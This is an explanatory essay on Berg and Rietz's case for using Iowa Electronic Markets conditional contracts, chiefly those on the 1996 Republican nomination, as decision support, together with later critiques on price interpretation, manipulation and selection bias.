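# Berg and Rietz on using the Iowa Electronic Markets to support decisions

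## The 1996 markets and how their contracts worked

Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argued that market prices can help people choose between options as well as forecast events. Their main example was the 1996 US presidential race. While the Republicans were still choosing a nominee, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) bet on how each possible nominee would do against the Democratic president, Bill Clinton.

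Joyce Berg worked in accounting and Thomas Rietz in finance at the University of Iowa, which has run the IEM since 1988 as a small real-money futures exchange for research and teaching. Traders there buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on a later event, such as an election. Economists call such a market a prediction market when its operators run it mainly for the forecasts in its prices.

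American parties pick their presidential candidates through months of state primaries and caucuses. Berg and Rietz thought this process was more likely to produce a candidate who pleased the party than one who pleased the country. A party that wanted above all to win would need to know, before choosing a candidate, how each contender would fare in November.

### The exchange and its contracts

Nearly 200 students and faculty members began trading on 1 June 1988, after Iowa's attorney general had allowed the project under a state law on office betting pools, according to Scientific American (2008). In June 1993 the federal futures regulator, the CFTC, gave the university a "no-action" letter, in effect a promise to leave the exchange alone. Angrist (1995), in *Iowa Market Takes Stock of Presidential Candidates*, attributed the letter to the small number of traders, the research purpose and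 the low ceiling on investment. Traders could open an account with $5 and invest no more than $500. In August 1995 the exchange had 3,700 accounts holding a little over $54,000, or about $15 each. It still runs election markets and, unlike Kalshi, still caps investment. Gruca and Rietz (2026) compared it with Kalshi, a far larger commercial exchange, in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*.

The exchange issues contracts only in bundles containing one of each contract in a market. A trader can buy a bundle from the exchange for $1 and sell a complete bundle back for $1 at any time. The contracts in a bundle always pay out a total of $1, so the exchange neither gains nor loses by issuing them, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Objects Traded in the IEM*.

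Bundles also keep the prices of the contracts in a set adding up to about $1. If the prices added up to $1.05, a trader could buy a bundle for $1, sell the contracts separately and keep five cents. If they added up to 95 cents, the trader could buy one of each contract and redeem the set for $1. The IEM does not allow short sales (selling a contract one does not own), but a trader who thinks one contract is overpriced can buy a bundle and sell only that contract.

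Berg and Rietz relied on the same feature when they read prices as forecasts. Because a full set always pays $1, traders as a group carry no risk. In theory, nobody then needs a discount for bearing risk, and each contract should trade at its expected payoff. This theory assumes idealised traders, and the real ones were often biased. In their chapter for Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), Berg and Rietz conceded that no theoretical model yet fitted both the exchange's accuracy and its traders' behaviour. The case for reading the prices as forecasts therefore rests mostly on the exchange's record.

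The IEM has used three main forms of contract:

- A vote-share contract pays $1 times a candidate's share of the two-party vote. A candidate who takes 32.4% of the votes cast for the two major parties earns the holder 32.4 cents, so the price is an expected share.
- A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price is a probability.
- A conditional contract usually pays like a vote-share contract, but only if some other event, such as a nomination, takes place. If that event fails to happen, the contract pays nothing.

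The exchange first used conditional contracts in the 1996 presidential race. Interpreting their prices takes some calculation because each price combines a probability with a vote share.

### Hanson's decision markets

Berg and Rietz (2003) took the idea of a "decision market" from the economist Robin Hanson, whose 1999 article on the subject they cite. Hanson used the term for a market that people run mainly so that its prices can guide a decision. In slides for a talk later that year, Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, proposed that traders estimate outcomes given particular choices, such as a company's share price given who runs it, test scores given school vouchers, or deaths in war given who becomes president. Decision makers can then compare the estimates for different choices. In his worked example, one set of contracts would give the probability that crime falls if gun control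 passes, another would give the probability that it falls if gun control does not pass, and the difference between the two would be the advice.

In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson dates the idea to 25 April 1996. In *Policy Markets*, the note he posted that day, he dismissed the Iowa exchange as at best indirectly relevant to policy because its traders bet on who would win an election, "not on what would happen then". The traders were indeed not betting on policy, but the IEM had by then already run a market very close to what he was describing, with a nomination in place of a policy and a vote share as the outcome.

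Whether that market was a decision market depends partly on its purpose. Berg and Rietz called the 1996 contracts "the only known set of large-scale conditional decision markets", and their design fits the label. But the university ran the markets for forecasting and research, and Berg and Rietz do not report that anyone in the Republican party consulted them. Their 2003 argument is about what the party and its voters could have done with the prices.

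### Three markets on one election

Berg and Rietz used three markets, which are easy to confuse because all three concerned the same race and two involved the Republican nomination. Only the vote-share market was conditional.

The Colin Powell nomination market opened on 30 June 1995. Powell was a retired general whom many people expected to run for president. One contract paid $1 if his name was placed in nomination at the Republican convention in August 1996, and the other paid $1 if it was not. This condition was easier to meet than winning the nomination, since a convention can consider several names. Trading was thin until about the start of September. In late August the "no" contract stood at 65.3 cents, which implied roughly a one-in-three chance that his name would be put forward. On 8 November 1995 he announced that he would not run, which effectively settled the question nine months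 before the contracts paid out.

The winner-takes-all election market was the oldest of the three. It opened on 25 October 1994, two years before the vote, with four contracts: Clinton, another Democrat, the Republican nominee, and anyone else. The contract for whoever received the most popular votes paid $1, regardless of the electoral college result. In late August 1995 the Clinton contract was priced at about 45 cents. The Republican contract covered whoever the party nominated, so its price combined the chances of strong and weak contenders. Republicans could use it to gauge their party's chances, but not to tell which candidate would improve them.

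The conditional vote-share market opened on 4 February 1996 with four pairs of contracts. Senator Bob Dole, the publisher Steve Forbes and Senator Phil Gramm each had a pair, and the fourth pair covered all other Republicans. In the Dole pair, V.DOLE paid $1 times Dole's share of the two-party vote if he won the Republican nomination, and CL|DOLE paid $1 times the Democratic nominee's share if Dole won the Republican nomination. "CL" stood for Clinton, who had no serious challenger, but the contract would have covered any Democratic nominee. The other pairs worked in the same way.

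The exchange added a fifth pair, for Lamar Alexander, on 19 February. Under the rules, a candidate got a separate pair once his price in the IEM's market on the Republican nomination passed ten cents. The exchange then replaced each "other Republican" contract with one Alexander contract and one new contract for the remaining field, and did the same on the Democratic side. Holders kept all their previous entitlements. Pat Buchanan stayed in the race longer than any of Dole's other rivals but never got a pair, so traders who wanted to bet on him had to use the "other" contracts.

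Under the prospectus, the losing pairs would "expire worthless" once the party had its official nominee. Someone who had paid 10 cents for a Forbes contract lost the 10 cents, however well Forbes might have done against Clinton. The Dole pair became an ordinary vote-share market, which paid out based on the November result.

The conditional phase effectively ended well before the convention. Gramm left the race on 14 February, before Alexander's pair existed. Alexander left on 6 March, Dole had nearly won the nomination by 12 March, and Forbes withdrew the next day. That gives 39 days of conditional prices, and the five pairs never all represented active candidates on the same day. Powell had dropped out three months before the market opened, so no contract gave a forecast of his vote share against Clinton. Berg and Rietz had to judge his strength indirectly, by comparing the Powell market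 with the winner-takes-all market.

### Getting a forecast out of a pair of prices

V.DOLE pays nothing if Dole loses the nomination and pays his vote share if he wins it. Write P for the probability that he wins the nomination, and S for the vote share that traders expect him to get in that case. Clinton's expected share in the same case is 1 − S, because the two shares of a two-party vote must add up to one. If prices equal expected payoffs, then:

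price of V.DOLE = P × S

price of CL|DOLE = P × (1 − S)

Add the two prices and S drops out:

V.DOLE + CL|DOLE = P

Divide the first price by that sum and P drops out:

V.DOLE ÷ (V.DOLE + CL|DOLE) = S

The sum of the two contracts' prices is Dole's chance of the nomination, and their ratio gives his conditional forecast, the share of the vote he can expect if he is nominated.

If V.DOLE traded at 36 cents and CL|DOLE at 40 cents, to use invented prices, their sum would imply a 76% chance that Dole wins the nomination. Dividing 36 by 76 gives 47.4%, his expected share of the vote against Clinton, who would take the other 52.6%. Berg and Rietz subtracted one share from the other to get a forecast margin, here a Republican defeat by 5.3 points. The price of V.DOLE depends on Dole's chance of nomination as well as his expected vote share, so 36 cents is not a forecast that he would win 36% of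 the vote. If he lost a few primaries and his chance of nomination halved, but nobody changed their view of how he would do in November, the prices would fall to 18 and 20 cents and his expected share would still be 47.4%.

The nomination chances calculated this way can be checked, because the IEM also ran a direct market on who would win the Republican nomination. Berg and Rietz found a correlation of 0.98 between Dole's chances as calculated from the pair and his chances in the direct market. Two series can move together at different levels, but the correlation is good evidence that traders understood what they were buying. The conditional shares, on which the comparison of candidates depends, could not be checked this way because there was no second market for them.

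The ratio is also sensitive to small price changes when a candidate has little chance of the nomination. Suppose, again with invented prices, that both contracts in a long shot's pair trade at 2 cents, which gives a conditional forecast of 50%. If one contract rises by a cent, the forecast jumps to 60%. A one-cent rise in V.DOLE, from 36 to 37 cents, would move Dole's forecast by less than a percentage point. Berg and Rietz acknowledged that this division could make the forecasts for weaker contenders unstable, a drawback for a method meant to help a party see whether it is overlooking someone.

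### Refunds in place of losing tickets

Later designs usually avoid the division by cancelling trades if their condition is not met. Hanson described the method in *Policy Markets*. To estimate the chance of war if Clinton won re-election, people would bet on war, and all bets would be cancelled if he lost. An explanation of futarchy (Hanson's proposal to let such markets decide policy) on the discussion site LessWrong uses the example of a firm choosing between Boston and Arcadia for a new store. Employees trade contracts on how well each store would do, and if the firm picks Boston, all trades in the Arcadia contracts are reversed.

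Under this rule, a Dole vote-share contract would have traded at 47.4 cents, and buyers would have gotten their money back if Dole had lost the nomination. Anyone could have read Dole's expected vote share as nominee directly from that price, without a second contract's price or any calculation, but the price would not have indicated whether he would be the nominee.

The difference matters to a trader who has an opinion about November but none about the primaries. Buying V.DOLE at 36 cents is a bet on both, so the trader can be right about Dole's appeal to the country and still lose the whole stake if he is not nominated. In 1996 a trader could avoid this with some extra trades. At the invented prices, the trader could buy 36 bundles for $36, sell the 36 CL|DOLE contracts in them for $14.40, and spend that $14.40 on 40 more V.DOLE. If Dole fails to win the nomination, the remaining contracts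 from the bundles pay exactly $36 and the trader breaks even. If he wins it, the trader makes money when Dole's share of the vote is above 47.4% and loses money when it is below. Buying 76 refundable contracts at 47.4 cents costs the same $36 and gives the same result in every case.

Hanson also pointed out in his note that people could avoid the paperwork of cancelling bets by trading assets that pay only in particular combinations of events. They could then calculate the conditional estimate from the ratio of two prices, as in the Iowa markets. In principle, the two designs produce the same forecast, and the refund mainly spares traders the extra steps. The refund helps less with long shots, because a trader who buys a refundable contract on a candidate with a 4% chance of the nomination has a 96% chance of getting the money back, and so has little reason to spend time getting the price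 right.

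## What Berg and Rietz concluded in 2003

Berg and Rietz concluded from the 1996 prices that Powell would have been a strong candidate against Clinton, that Dole was a weak one, and that throughout the primaries at least one other Republican looked stronger than Dole. They based the conclusion about Powell, and part of the case against Dole, on whether Clinton's chances of winning the election rose or fell with the Republican's chances of winning the nomination. They compared Dole with his rivals using the conditional forecasts.

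### Powell and 8 November 1995

Between 1 September 1995 and 15 January 1996, Clinton's price in the winner-takes-all market tended to fall when Powell's rose, with a correlation of -0.60. A regression on the same days gave a small slope of -0.044. On that line, Clinton had a 45% chance of winning if Powell was certain to stay out, and a 41% chance if Powell's name was certain to be put before the convention.

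Two prices can also be strongly correlated over four months when each drifts for its own reasons, so Berg and Rietz looked at daily changes as well. Much of the evidence from those changes comes from 8 November, the day Powell withdrew. Excluding that day weakens the correlation from -0.39 to -0.14, which is significant at the 90% level but not at 95% and accounts for about 2% of the variation in Clinton's daily price changes.

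At 8:10 that morning, Central time, Powell announced that he would hold a press conference in the afternoon. Within minutes the price of the "yes" contract fell from above 60 cents to almost nothing, more than seven hours before he said publicly that he would not run. In their chapter for Hahn and Tetlock, Berg and Rietz attributed the fall to traders deducing that there would be no campaign, since they knew that news was coming but had heard few rumours of a campaign committee.

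Some traders may have heard Powell's decision before he announced it. Republican sources were saying before the press conference that he would not run, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. A reporter opened the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1995) at 1:20 p.m. Eastern time by stating the decision as a fact, nearly three hours before Powell confirmed it. It is harder to explain why traders still put his chances above 60% the day before. The Independent reported that signs of a withdrawal had mounted for several days and that Powell had given no sign of building a national organisation. A 60% forecast should fail four times in ten, so one failure proves little. Still, the episode is better evidence of how fast traders reacted than of how well they had judged Powell's intentions.

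Clinton's price jumped by 4.66 standard deviations the same day. This is the closest thing in the data to an experiment, because the news about Powell was sudden and Clinton's price moved in the direction that Berg and Rietz's argument implies. But some of Clinton's gain may have come from the previous day's elections, in which Republicans failed to win the governorship of Kentucky and the legislatures of Virginia and Maine.

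The Powell contract paid if someone placed his name in nomination, even if he then lost the nomination. Suppose traders thought he would win in only half the cases where his name went forward. If the 4.4 points came entirely from those cases, Clinton would have lost about 8.8 points with Powell as the nominee. The slope could therefore understate Powell's strength, but nobody can say by how much, because the exchange had no contract on Powell as the nominee.

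### Dole and his rivals

For Dole the relationship was the opposite. Between 4 February and 13 March 1996, Clinton's chance of winning rose with Dole's chance of being nominated, with a correlation of 0.55. The regression, on 41 observations, had a slope of 0.066, so a rise in Dole's chance of nomination from zero to 100% was associated with a rise of 6.6 percentage points in Clinton's chance of winning. When Berg and Rietz instead used the share of convention delegates that Dole had won to date, the correlation was 0.65.

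All of these figures use levels. Berg and Rietz did not report the correlation of daily changes for Dole, although using daily changes had weakened the Powell correlation from -0.60 to -0.14. Dole's chances passed 90% around the time Alexander left the race on 6 March and stayed above it. Anything else that lifted Clinton during those five weeks would also have produced a positive correlation. The delegate count has the same weakness.

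The conditional forecasts had Clinton beating Dole by 5.18 points on average. Dole led on only one day, 5 March, by 0.3 points. Dole's active rivals, averaged together, led Clinton by 0.86 points. Of these rivals, only Alexander looked significantly likely to lose. The best of the others was always ahead of Dole and, according to Berg and Rietz, also ahead of Clinton.

In November Clinton beat Dole by 9.2 points of the two-party vote. The average forecast had therefore understated the margin by four points, or missed each candidate's share of the vote by about two, which is respectable eight months before an election. But none of the other forecasts could be checked. Forbes, Gramm and Alexander never faced Clinton, so no result could confirm that they would have done better than Dole, and the claim that Republicans picked the wrong candidate depends on their forecasts as well as Dole's.

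The half of their conclusion that nobody could check also came from the least reliable prices. Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 conditional contracts in 39 days, which Berg and Rietz considered quite active. The sums were tiny, though, because no contract could pay more than $1 and most cost far less. Gramm's pair accounted for 465 contracts, more than half of them traded on a single day. Forbes's pair traded more than Dole's (2,985 contracts to 1,777), but volume does little to steady a forecast if the contracts cost only a few cents.

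The prices of all the pairs had to add up to about $1, so once Dole's pair was worth more than 90 cents, the contracts on everyone else were worth less than 10 cents in total. When both contracts in a pair cost 2 cents, a one-cent rise in the Republican contract changes the forecast from a tie with Clinton to a 20-point Republican victory. Berg and Rietz mention that even after every named rival had left the race, prices still favoured the Republicans if they nominated someone other than Dole, but that finding depends on contracts priced at only a few cents.

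Berg and Rietz thought some of the movement in the rivals' forecasts reflected real news about less familiar candidates. For instance, Forbes's forecast improved after he did surprisingly well in Delaware and Arizona, and Gramm's jumped and then fell around the Louisiana caucuses. They may be right, but noise alone could produce much of the rivals' apparent advantage over Dole.

The claim that some rival always looked stronger than Dole relies on the best forecast from up to three rival pairs active at any time, and the best of three noisy forecasts will usually be too high. The average forecast for the rivals had a standard deviation of 6.64 points. If three candidates would all really lose to Clinton by 5.18 points, like Dole, and each forecast had independent random errors with that standard deviation, the best of the three would show a lead over Clinton of about 0.4 points on an average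 day.

Comparing averages avoids this problem, and Berg and Rietz found the gap between Dole and the rest highly significant (t = -5.5). But an ordinary t-test assumes that the days are independent. Each day's price is usually close to the previous day's, so 39 days of prices contain much less information than 39 independent forecasts.

The prices of cheap contracts can also be biased. Berg and Rietz used the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell as the price. If nobody bids for a nearly worthless contract and the lowest seller asks 2 cents, the midpoint is 1 cent. For a long shot with a 4% chance of the nomination who would lose to Clinton by 10 points, the fair prices of the two contracts are 1.8 and 2.2 cents. If each is overpriced by one cent, the forecast defeat shrinks to 6.7 points. Equal overpricing moves every long shot's forecast towards a tie with Clinton,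 and a tie is better than the result the prices implied for Dole. Equal underpricing would do the opposite. The rivals' average lead of 0.86 points is close to a tie. It may mean that traders rated them higher than Dole, or only that their prices contained little information about November.

### Advice for the party, and other uses

Berg and Rietz had few doubts about how Republicans could have used the prices. Voters could have moved their support and donations from Dole to stronger candidates. Candidates could have used the forecasts to decide whether to stay in the race, or cited them to win over voters who cared about beating Clinton. The party could have put resources behind someone else and tried harder to recruit Powell, though the prices might not have done much to persuade him. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted him as saying that, despite every effort, he did not have the passion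 for political life that he had felt as a soldier.

Berg and Rietz also raised a more radical possibility, that parties could "abandon the primary/caucus system altogether" and let conditional markets pick the most viable candidate. The market would then replace the voters' decision instead of informing it. Voters who consult a forecast can weigh it against what else they know, and can ignore it if it rests on a few two-cent trades. A party that replaced its primaries with a market would need some other safeguard, and Berg and Rietz did not propose one. They made the suggestion in a single sentence and ended their election example more modestly, saying that the Democrats might consider such systems for 2004.

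Berg and Rietz set two conditions for using markets to support decisions. The best decision must depend critically on forecasts, including forecasts of what would follow from each option, and a market must be able to combine scattered information better than existing methods do. Choosing a nominee meets the first condition if the party mainly wants to win, but it is less clear whether it meets the second. Berg and Rietz cited the exchange's record against opinion polls, but that record comes from ordinary vote-share markets, where traders had a known pair of candidates to assess and every contract eventually paid out.

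Their other examples came from business and energy. A film studio could show test audiences several endings and let them trade contracts on box-office revenue, conditional on which ending the studio chose. It would then release the film with the ending that had the highest forecast. The example fits the two conditions fairly well, since the studio controls the choice and the viewers know something that executives do not. It has the familiar drawback that only one ending reaches cinemas, so the studio never learns whether the forecasts for the others were right.

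Ordinary oil futures give one expected price, which mixes the price in peacetime with the price if war breaks out in the Middle East. Conditional contracts could separate the two and also show the chance of war. Berg and Rietz thought that households could use this information to decide when to buy heating oil or replace a furnace, that oil companies could use it to plan exploration, and that governments could use it to manage their reserves. Most of them would be preparing for a war they had no say in, so they would need to know what oil would cost if war broke out, but not whether the war caused that price. A party choosing a nominee faces a harder question, because it needs to know what effect its own choice would have.

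### Manski's objection

The calculations so far treat the price of a winner-takes-all contract as a probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, named Berg and Rietz's paper among those that did this and argued that nobody had properly justified it.

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out what can be inferred from prices in a simple market. Each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to the trader's opinion, and spends all of it on whichever contract seems underpriced. If a "yes" contract costs 75 cents and a "no" contract 25, three times as much money must go into "yes" as into "no", because the exchange issues the two in equal numbers. So 75% of traders think the event has more than a 75% chance, but their average estimate could be anywhere between 56% and 94%. In general, if the price is π, the average is between π² and 2π - π².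 For Powell's contract at 60 cents, the range would be 36% to 84%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this was a worst case, because Manski's traders bet everything they have even when the price differs only slightly from their own estimate. More cautious traders bet more when they disagree more with the price, so the price depends on the strength of opinions as well as their number. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals their average belief. Under other assumptions, the two typically differed by no more than about one percentage point when traders' estimates were spread over a ten-point range.

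Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried their models on the 2004 election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated from these two facts, under various assumptions, that the average belief about Bush's chance of winning was between 54% and 59%.

The reply largely supports reading Clinton's price as the traders' average belief, because that price stayed in the middle of the range. It gives much less support for reading the prices of Dole's rivals that way. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warned that prices could be less trustworthy near $0 or $1, when opinions differ widely, or when something restricts trading. Contracts on long shots traded near $0, and the IEM's $500 limit restricted every trader. Dividing one price by another removes an error only if the error inflates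 both by the same percentage. Even an accurate measure of traders' average belief is a good forecast only if the traders are well informed, and neither paper could establish whether they were for a contest between Clinton and Forbes.

### Attempts to move the prices

A party that followed market prices would also give people a reason to manipulate them. In the introduction to their volume, Hahn and Tetlock noted that manipulation might be a greater danger where traders had a large stake in the decision itself. Berg and Rietz did not discuss manipulation in 2003 but covered it at length in their chapter for that volume, using some evidence from the 1996 primaries.

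Pat Buchanan suggested on his website that supporters could help him by trading on the IEM. One trader spent $348 on Buchanan contracts in the Republican nomination market on 27 February 1996 and helped push his price up by 4 cents. The trader sold at least some of them later that day for $98, and any that remained eventually became worthless. Berg and Rietz found another rise of about 4 cents, also short-lived, after several new traders placed large orders on a day when three states held primaries. They could not tell whether those traders were trying to help Buchanan, making beginners' mistakes or reacting to bad exit polls.

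Prices usually recovered quickly. In the 2004 presidential market, the largest jump from a single order that ran through several sellers' offers was 11 cents, and almost all of it disappeared within an hour. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, tested the exchange during the 2000 election by making a series of random trades, which made up about 2% of the market's volume. Prices typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours. Berg and Rietz considered this attack small, since 113 traders had placed orders of 500 contracts or more in the same market.

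The exchange's rules help explain the recovery. In *Market Design, Manipulation, and Accuracy in Political Prediction Markets* (2014), Berg and Rietz described a manipulator who offers 53 cents for one candidate while buyers are still offering 48 cents for the opponent. The two prices add up to $1.01, so other traders can profit by buying $1 bundles and selling the contracts separately until the gap closes. To hold the false price, the manipulator must also push down the opponent's price, with no more than $500 to spend. Berg and Rietz concluded that manipulation attempts had "transitory price effects at best".

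A brief effect may be enough for someone who wants publicity. Rhode and Strumpf also studied TradeSports, a commercial exchange based in Dublin, where one trader's sales in October 2004 cut Bush's price from 54 points to 10 in three minutes. The price recovered quickly, but newspapers reported the attack. The attack involved about $20,000, a tenth of the price of a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal. In a primary campaign, where a reputation as a likely winner attracts votes and money, a brief false lead might be worth paying for.

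The contracts on Dole's rivals would have been much cheaper to manipulate than a main election market. A hundred contracts at 3 cents cost $3, and that was about a full day's trading, or more, in any of the rivals' pairs. Arbitrage gives little protection at that scale, because a one-cent distortion offers at most a cent of profit on each bundle, and the gaps between buying and selling prices across eight or ten contracts can easily cancel that profit. There is no sign that anyone manipulated these prices in 1996. But Berg and Rietz's main argument against lasting manipulation was that IEM prices had proved accurate, and that argument doesn't cover conditional forecasts that were never tested against a result. If the price for Forbes had been distorted, no election result would have exposed it, because his contracts ended when he lost the nomination.

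Berg and Rietz warned in 2006 that lessons from the IEM "may have limited generalizability" because the costs and benefits of manipulation differ between markets. A later experiment supports their warning. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users at the time traded a currency they could convert into charitable donations. They chose at random whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. The initial ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. A follow-up in markets using a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

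The average market in the main experiment had only 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet. They suggest the modest size of their trades made the new prices look plausible. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, more trading or a matching question on another forecasting site. The pairs on Dole's rivals had little money in them, and traders had no second market from which to judge what vote share to expect.

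## The 2004 markets and the problem of cause and effect

Berg and Rietz had suggested that Democrats might consult conditional markets before choosing a nominee for 2004, and the IEM made this possible. It opened a vote-share market on 21 February 2003, almost a year earlier in the campaign than in 1996, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information*. The market eventually had eight pairs of contracts, seven for named Democrats and one for any other nominee. The pairs worked as they had in 1996, except that this time the Democratic nominee was unknown.

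Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, published the closing prices for 29 January 2004, when John Kerry was already the clear favourite for the nomination. The prices of the three leading pairs gave these forecasts:

| Candidate | Democrat's contract | Republican's contract | Chance of nomination | Vote share if nominated | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Kerry | 34.4 cents | 34.2 cents | 68.6% | 50.1% | 48.8% |
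| John Edwards | 8.2 cents | 6.6 cents | 14.8% | 55.4% | – |
| Howard Dean | 4.0 cents | 4.7 cents | 8.7% | 46.0% | – |

Kerry's actual share comes from the American Presidency Project's vote totals. The forecast was off by about 1.4 points, which is a good result nine months before the election, but it wrongly showed him winning narrowly.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz pointed out that a Democrat who cared only about beating George W. Bush would apparently have done best to back Edwards. They mentioned that Berg and Rietz had made a related argument about 1996, then explained why Democrats should be careful about acting on this implication.

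One reason for care is that forecasts based on cheap contracts are sensitive to small price changes. If Edwards's contract had cost one cent less and the matching Republican contract one cent more, his forecast would have been 48.6%, below Kerry's. Closing prices can be wrong by much more than a cent. In Hahn and Tetlock's volume, Berg and Rietz described an evening in October 2004 when two traders drove Kerry's vote-share contract from 48.8 cents to 70 cents in about six minutes. The last trade before midnight was at 65 cents, and the next, early in the morning, was at 48. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had a different objection, which would apply even if every price were exactly right.

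### The selection effect

Suppose traders arrive at a price by imagining hundreds of ways the campaign could go and averaging the results. Edwards's 55.4% is then an average over only the scenarios in which he wins the nomination, about 15 in every 100. A party that simply picked him could be in any of the 100, including the 85 that this average leaves out.

Write P for his chance of the nomination and S for his expected vote share in the scenarios where he wins it, as before. Write T for the share he would get in all the other scenarios if the party nominated him anyway. His expected share if the party simply chose him is:

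P × S + (1 − P) × T

The IEM's prices give P and S, but no contract had a payoff that depended on T. For Edwards, T has 85% of the weight. If T were 48%, his expected share as the party's choice would be 49.1%, and nominating him because of the 55.4% forecast could have lost Democrats votes. Kerry's forecast needs the same correction, but T has only 31% of the weight for him.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz gave several reasons why S might be higher than T. Edwards was behind in the delegate count, so he could probably overtake Kerry only if he proved to be an extraordinary politician, who would also do well in November. Perhaps he could win the nomination only if something energised Southern Democrats, who would then help him against Bush as well. Or perhaps he was thin-skinned and would quit if the Democrats seemed likely to lose the White House. In that case he would be the nominee only when the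 party's prospects were good, and his high forecast would reflect those prospects more than his own strength as a candidate.

Robin Hanson had already called this problem "decision selection bias" in the 1999 article that Berg and Rietz cited. Their advice to Republicans still relied on the conditional forecasts without accounting for this bias.

The same effect probably inflated the forecasts for all of Dole's rivals in 1996. Forbes, Gramm and Alexander could win the nomination only by doing much better with voters than traders expected, and a candidate who did that would also look stronger against Clinton. Dole could win without such a surprise. Once his chance of the nomination passed 90%, his forecast covered that share of the possible scenarios, and the forecasts for all the other candidates together covered only the rest.

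The rivals' average margin against Clinton was about six points better than Dole's, a difference of three points in vote share. A selection effect of that size would explain the whole gap. Nobody can measure the effect from the prices, and it could instead have made the rivals look weaker, for instance if a rival could beat Dole only after a fight that split the party. So even if traders priced every contract perfectly, the forecasts cannot establish that Republicans would have done better by choosing someone else.

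### Bush, bin Laden and the stock market

Conditional markets can also cover events that no party controls. In *Experimental Political Betting Markets and the 2004 Election*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz described three contracts that they had persuaded TradeSports, a Dublin exchange, to offer. Each paid $100 if Bush won re-election and a specified event also occurred: the capture of Osama bin Laden before the election, a fall in unemployment to 5% or below, or a terror alert at the highest level.

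The contract on both bin Laden's capture and Bush's re-election cost $9, and a contract on the capture, whoever won the election, cost $9.90. Dividing the first price by the second gives Bush a 91% chance of re-election if bin Laden was captured. A contract on Bush's re-election, with or without the capture, cost $66.60. Subtracting $9 leaves $57.60 for the cases in which he won without the capture, and dividing that by the 90.1% chance of no capture gives him a 64% chance of re-election if bin Laden was not captured. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that the election depended more on bin Laden's capture than on any amount of campaign strategy.

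A gap of 90 cents between two contracts is weak support for that conclusion. If the capture contract had cost a dollar more, the 91% would have been 83%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cautioned that the markets were thin, that the traders might be unrepresentative, and that small probabilities are hard to judge. Still, the causal reading is more plausible here than for Edwards, because Bush's popularity would have done little to help anyone find bin Laden. The unemployment contract is harder to interpret. Trading in June implied that Bush had at least an 80% chance if the economy improved, but a fall in unemployment would have come with other good economic news, and the prices do not show how much each would have helped him.

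The same difficulty misled people who compared Bush's chances with share prices. During 2004 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose and fell with the price of Bush's re-election contract on TradeSports. A regression of the index on the contract price implied that shares would be worth about 20% more if Bush were certain to win than if he were certain to lose. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reported in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* that several commentators took this difference as the effect of his re-election. Berg and Rietz had used the same kind of regression to relate Clinton's chances to those of Powell and Dole.

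The state of the economy could have moved both prices. When a disappointing jobs report came out three weeks before the election, Bush's contract fell by 1.5 percentage points and S&P futures fell by about 0.5%. Dividing the second drop by the first would put the effect of his re-election on stock prices at 33%, although the report contained no news about what he would do for shareholders. A regression on changes in the two prices, instead of their levels, gave a smaller effect of 8% to 16%, but it did not remove the influence of economic news.

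Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore looked for moments when Bush's chances changed for reasons unrelated to the economy. During and just after the third presidential debate, his contract fell by 3 points while the S&P rose slightly. Allowing for normal fluctuations in the index, they estimated that the effect of his re-election on it was between −9.3% and +2.7%.

Price movements on election day allowed a more precise estimate. Between 3 and 6 p.m., websites leaked exit polls that pointed to a Kerry victory. Bush's price fell from 55 to 30 and the S&P fell by 1%, which implies an effect of 4%. When the actual results contradicted the exit polls later that evening, Bush's price rose from 30 to over 90 and the index gained about 1.5%, which implies an effect of 2.5%. Investors seemed to prefer Bush, but the simple regression had overstated the preference at least fivefold.

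### Five contracts and a scandal

Economists call an event like the leaked exit polls an instrumental variable. It changes the factor whose effect they want to measure, here Bush's chance of winning, and affects the outcome only through that factor. For a nomination, the ideal event would change who becomes the nominee without changing how well that nominee would do in November.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz had first proposed the simpler approach of writing a contract on whatever might be causing the selection. For instance, a contract on whether a candidate would drop out early would help show how much of Edwards's forecast came from his supposed tendency to quit in bad years. But they doubted that an exchange could write contracts on everything that mattered, because many of a politician's important traits are hard to observe.

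Their chapter for Hahn and Tetlock proposed using an instrumental variable instead. The example was a sex scandal that hurt Edwards's only rival. Nobody would have to wait for a scandal, because an exchange could sell five contracts in advance:

- P1 is the price of $1 if Edwards wins the nomination.
- P2 is the price of $1 if Edwards wins the nomination and the scandal occurs.
- P3 is the price of $1 if the scandal occurs.
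- P4 is the price of $1 times the Democratic vote share if Edwards wins the nomination and the scandal occurs.
- P5 is the price of $1 times the Democratic vote share if Edwards wins the nomination.

The estimate of Edwards's vote share is then:

(P4/P3 − P5) ÷ (P2/P3 − P1)

The chapter prints this formula with misplaced brackets, but its derivation leads to the version above. P2/P3 is Edwards's chance of the nomination given a scandal, so the second bracket is how much the scandal raises that chance. The first bracket is how much the scandal raises the expected payout of the vote-share contract.

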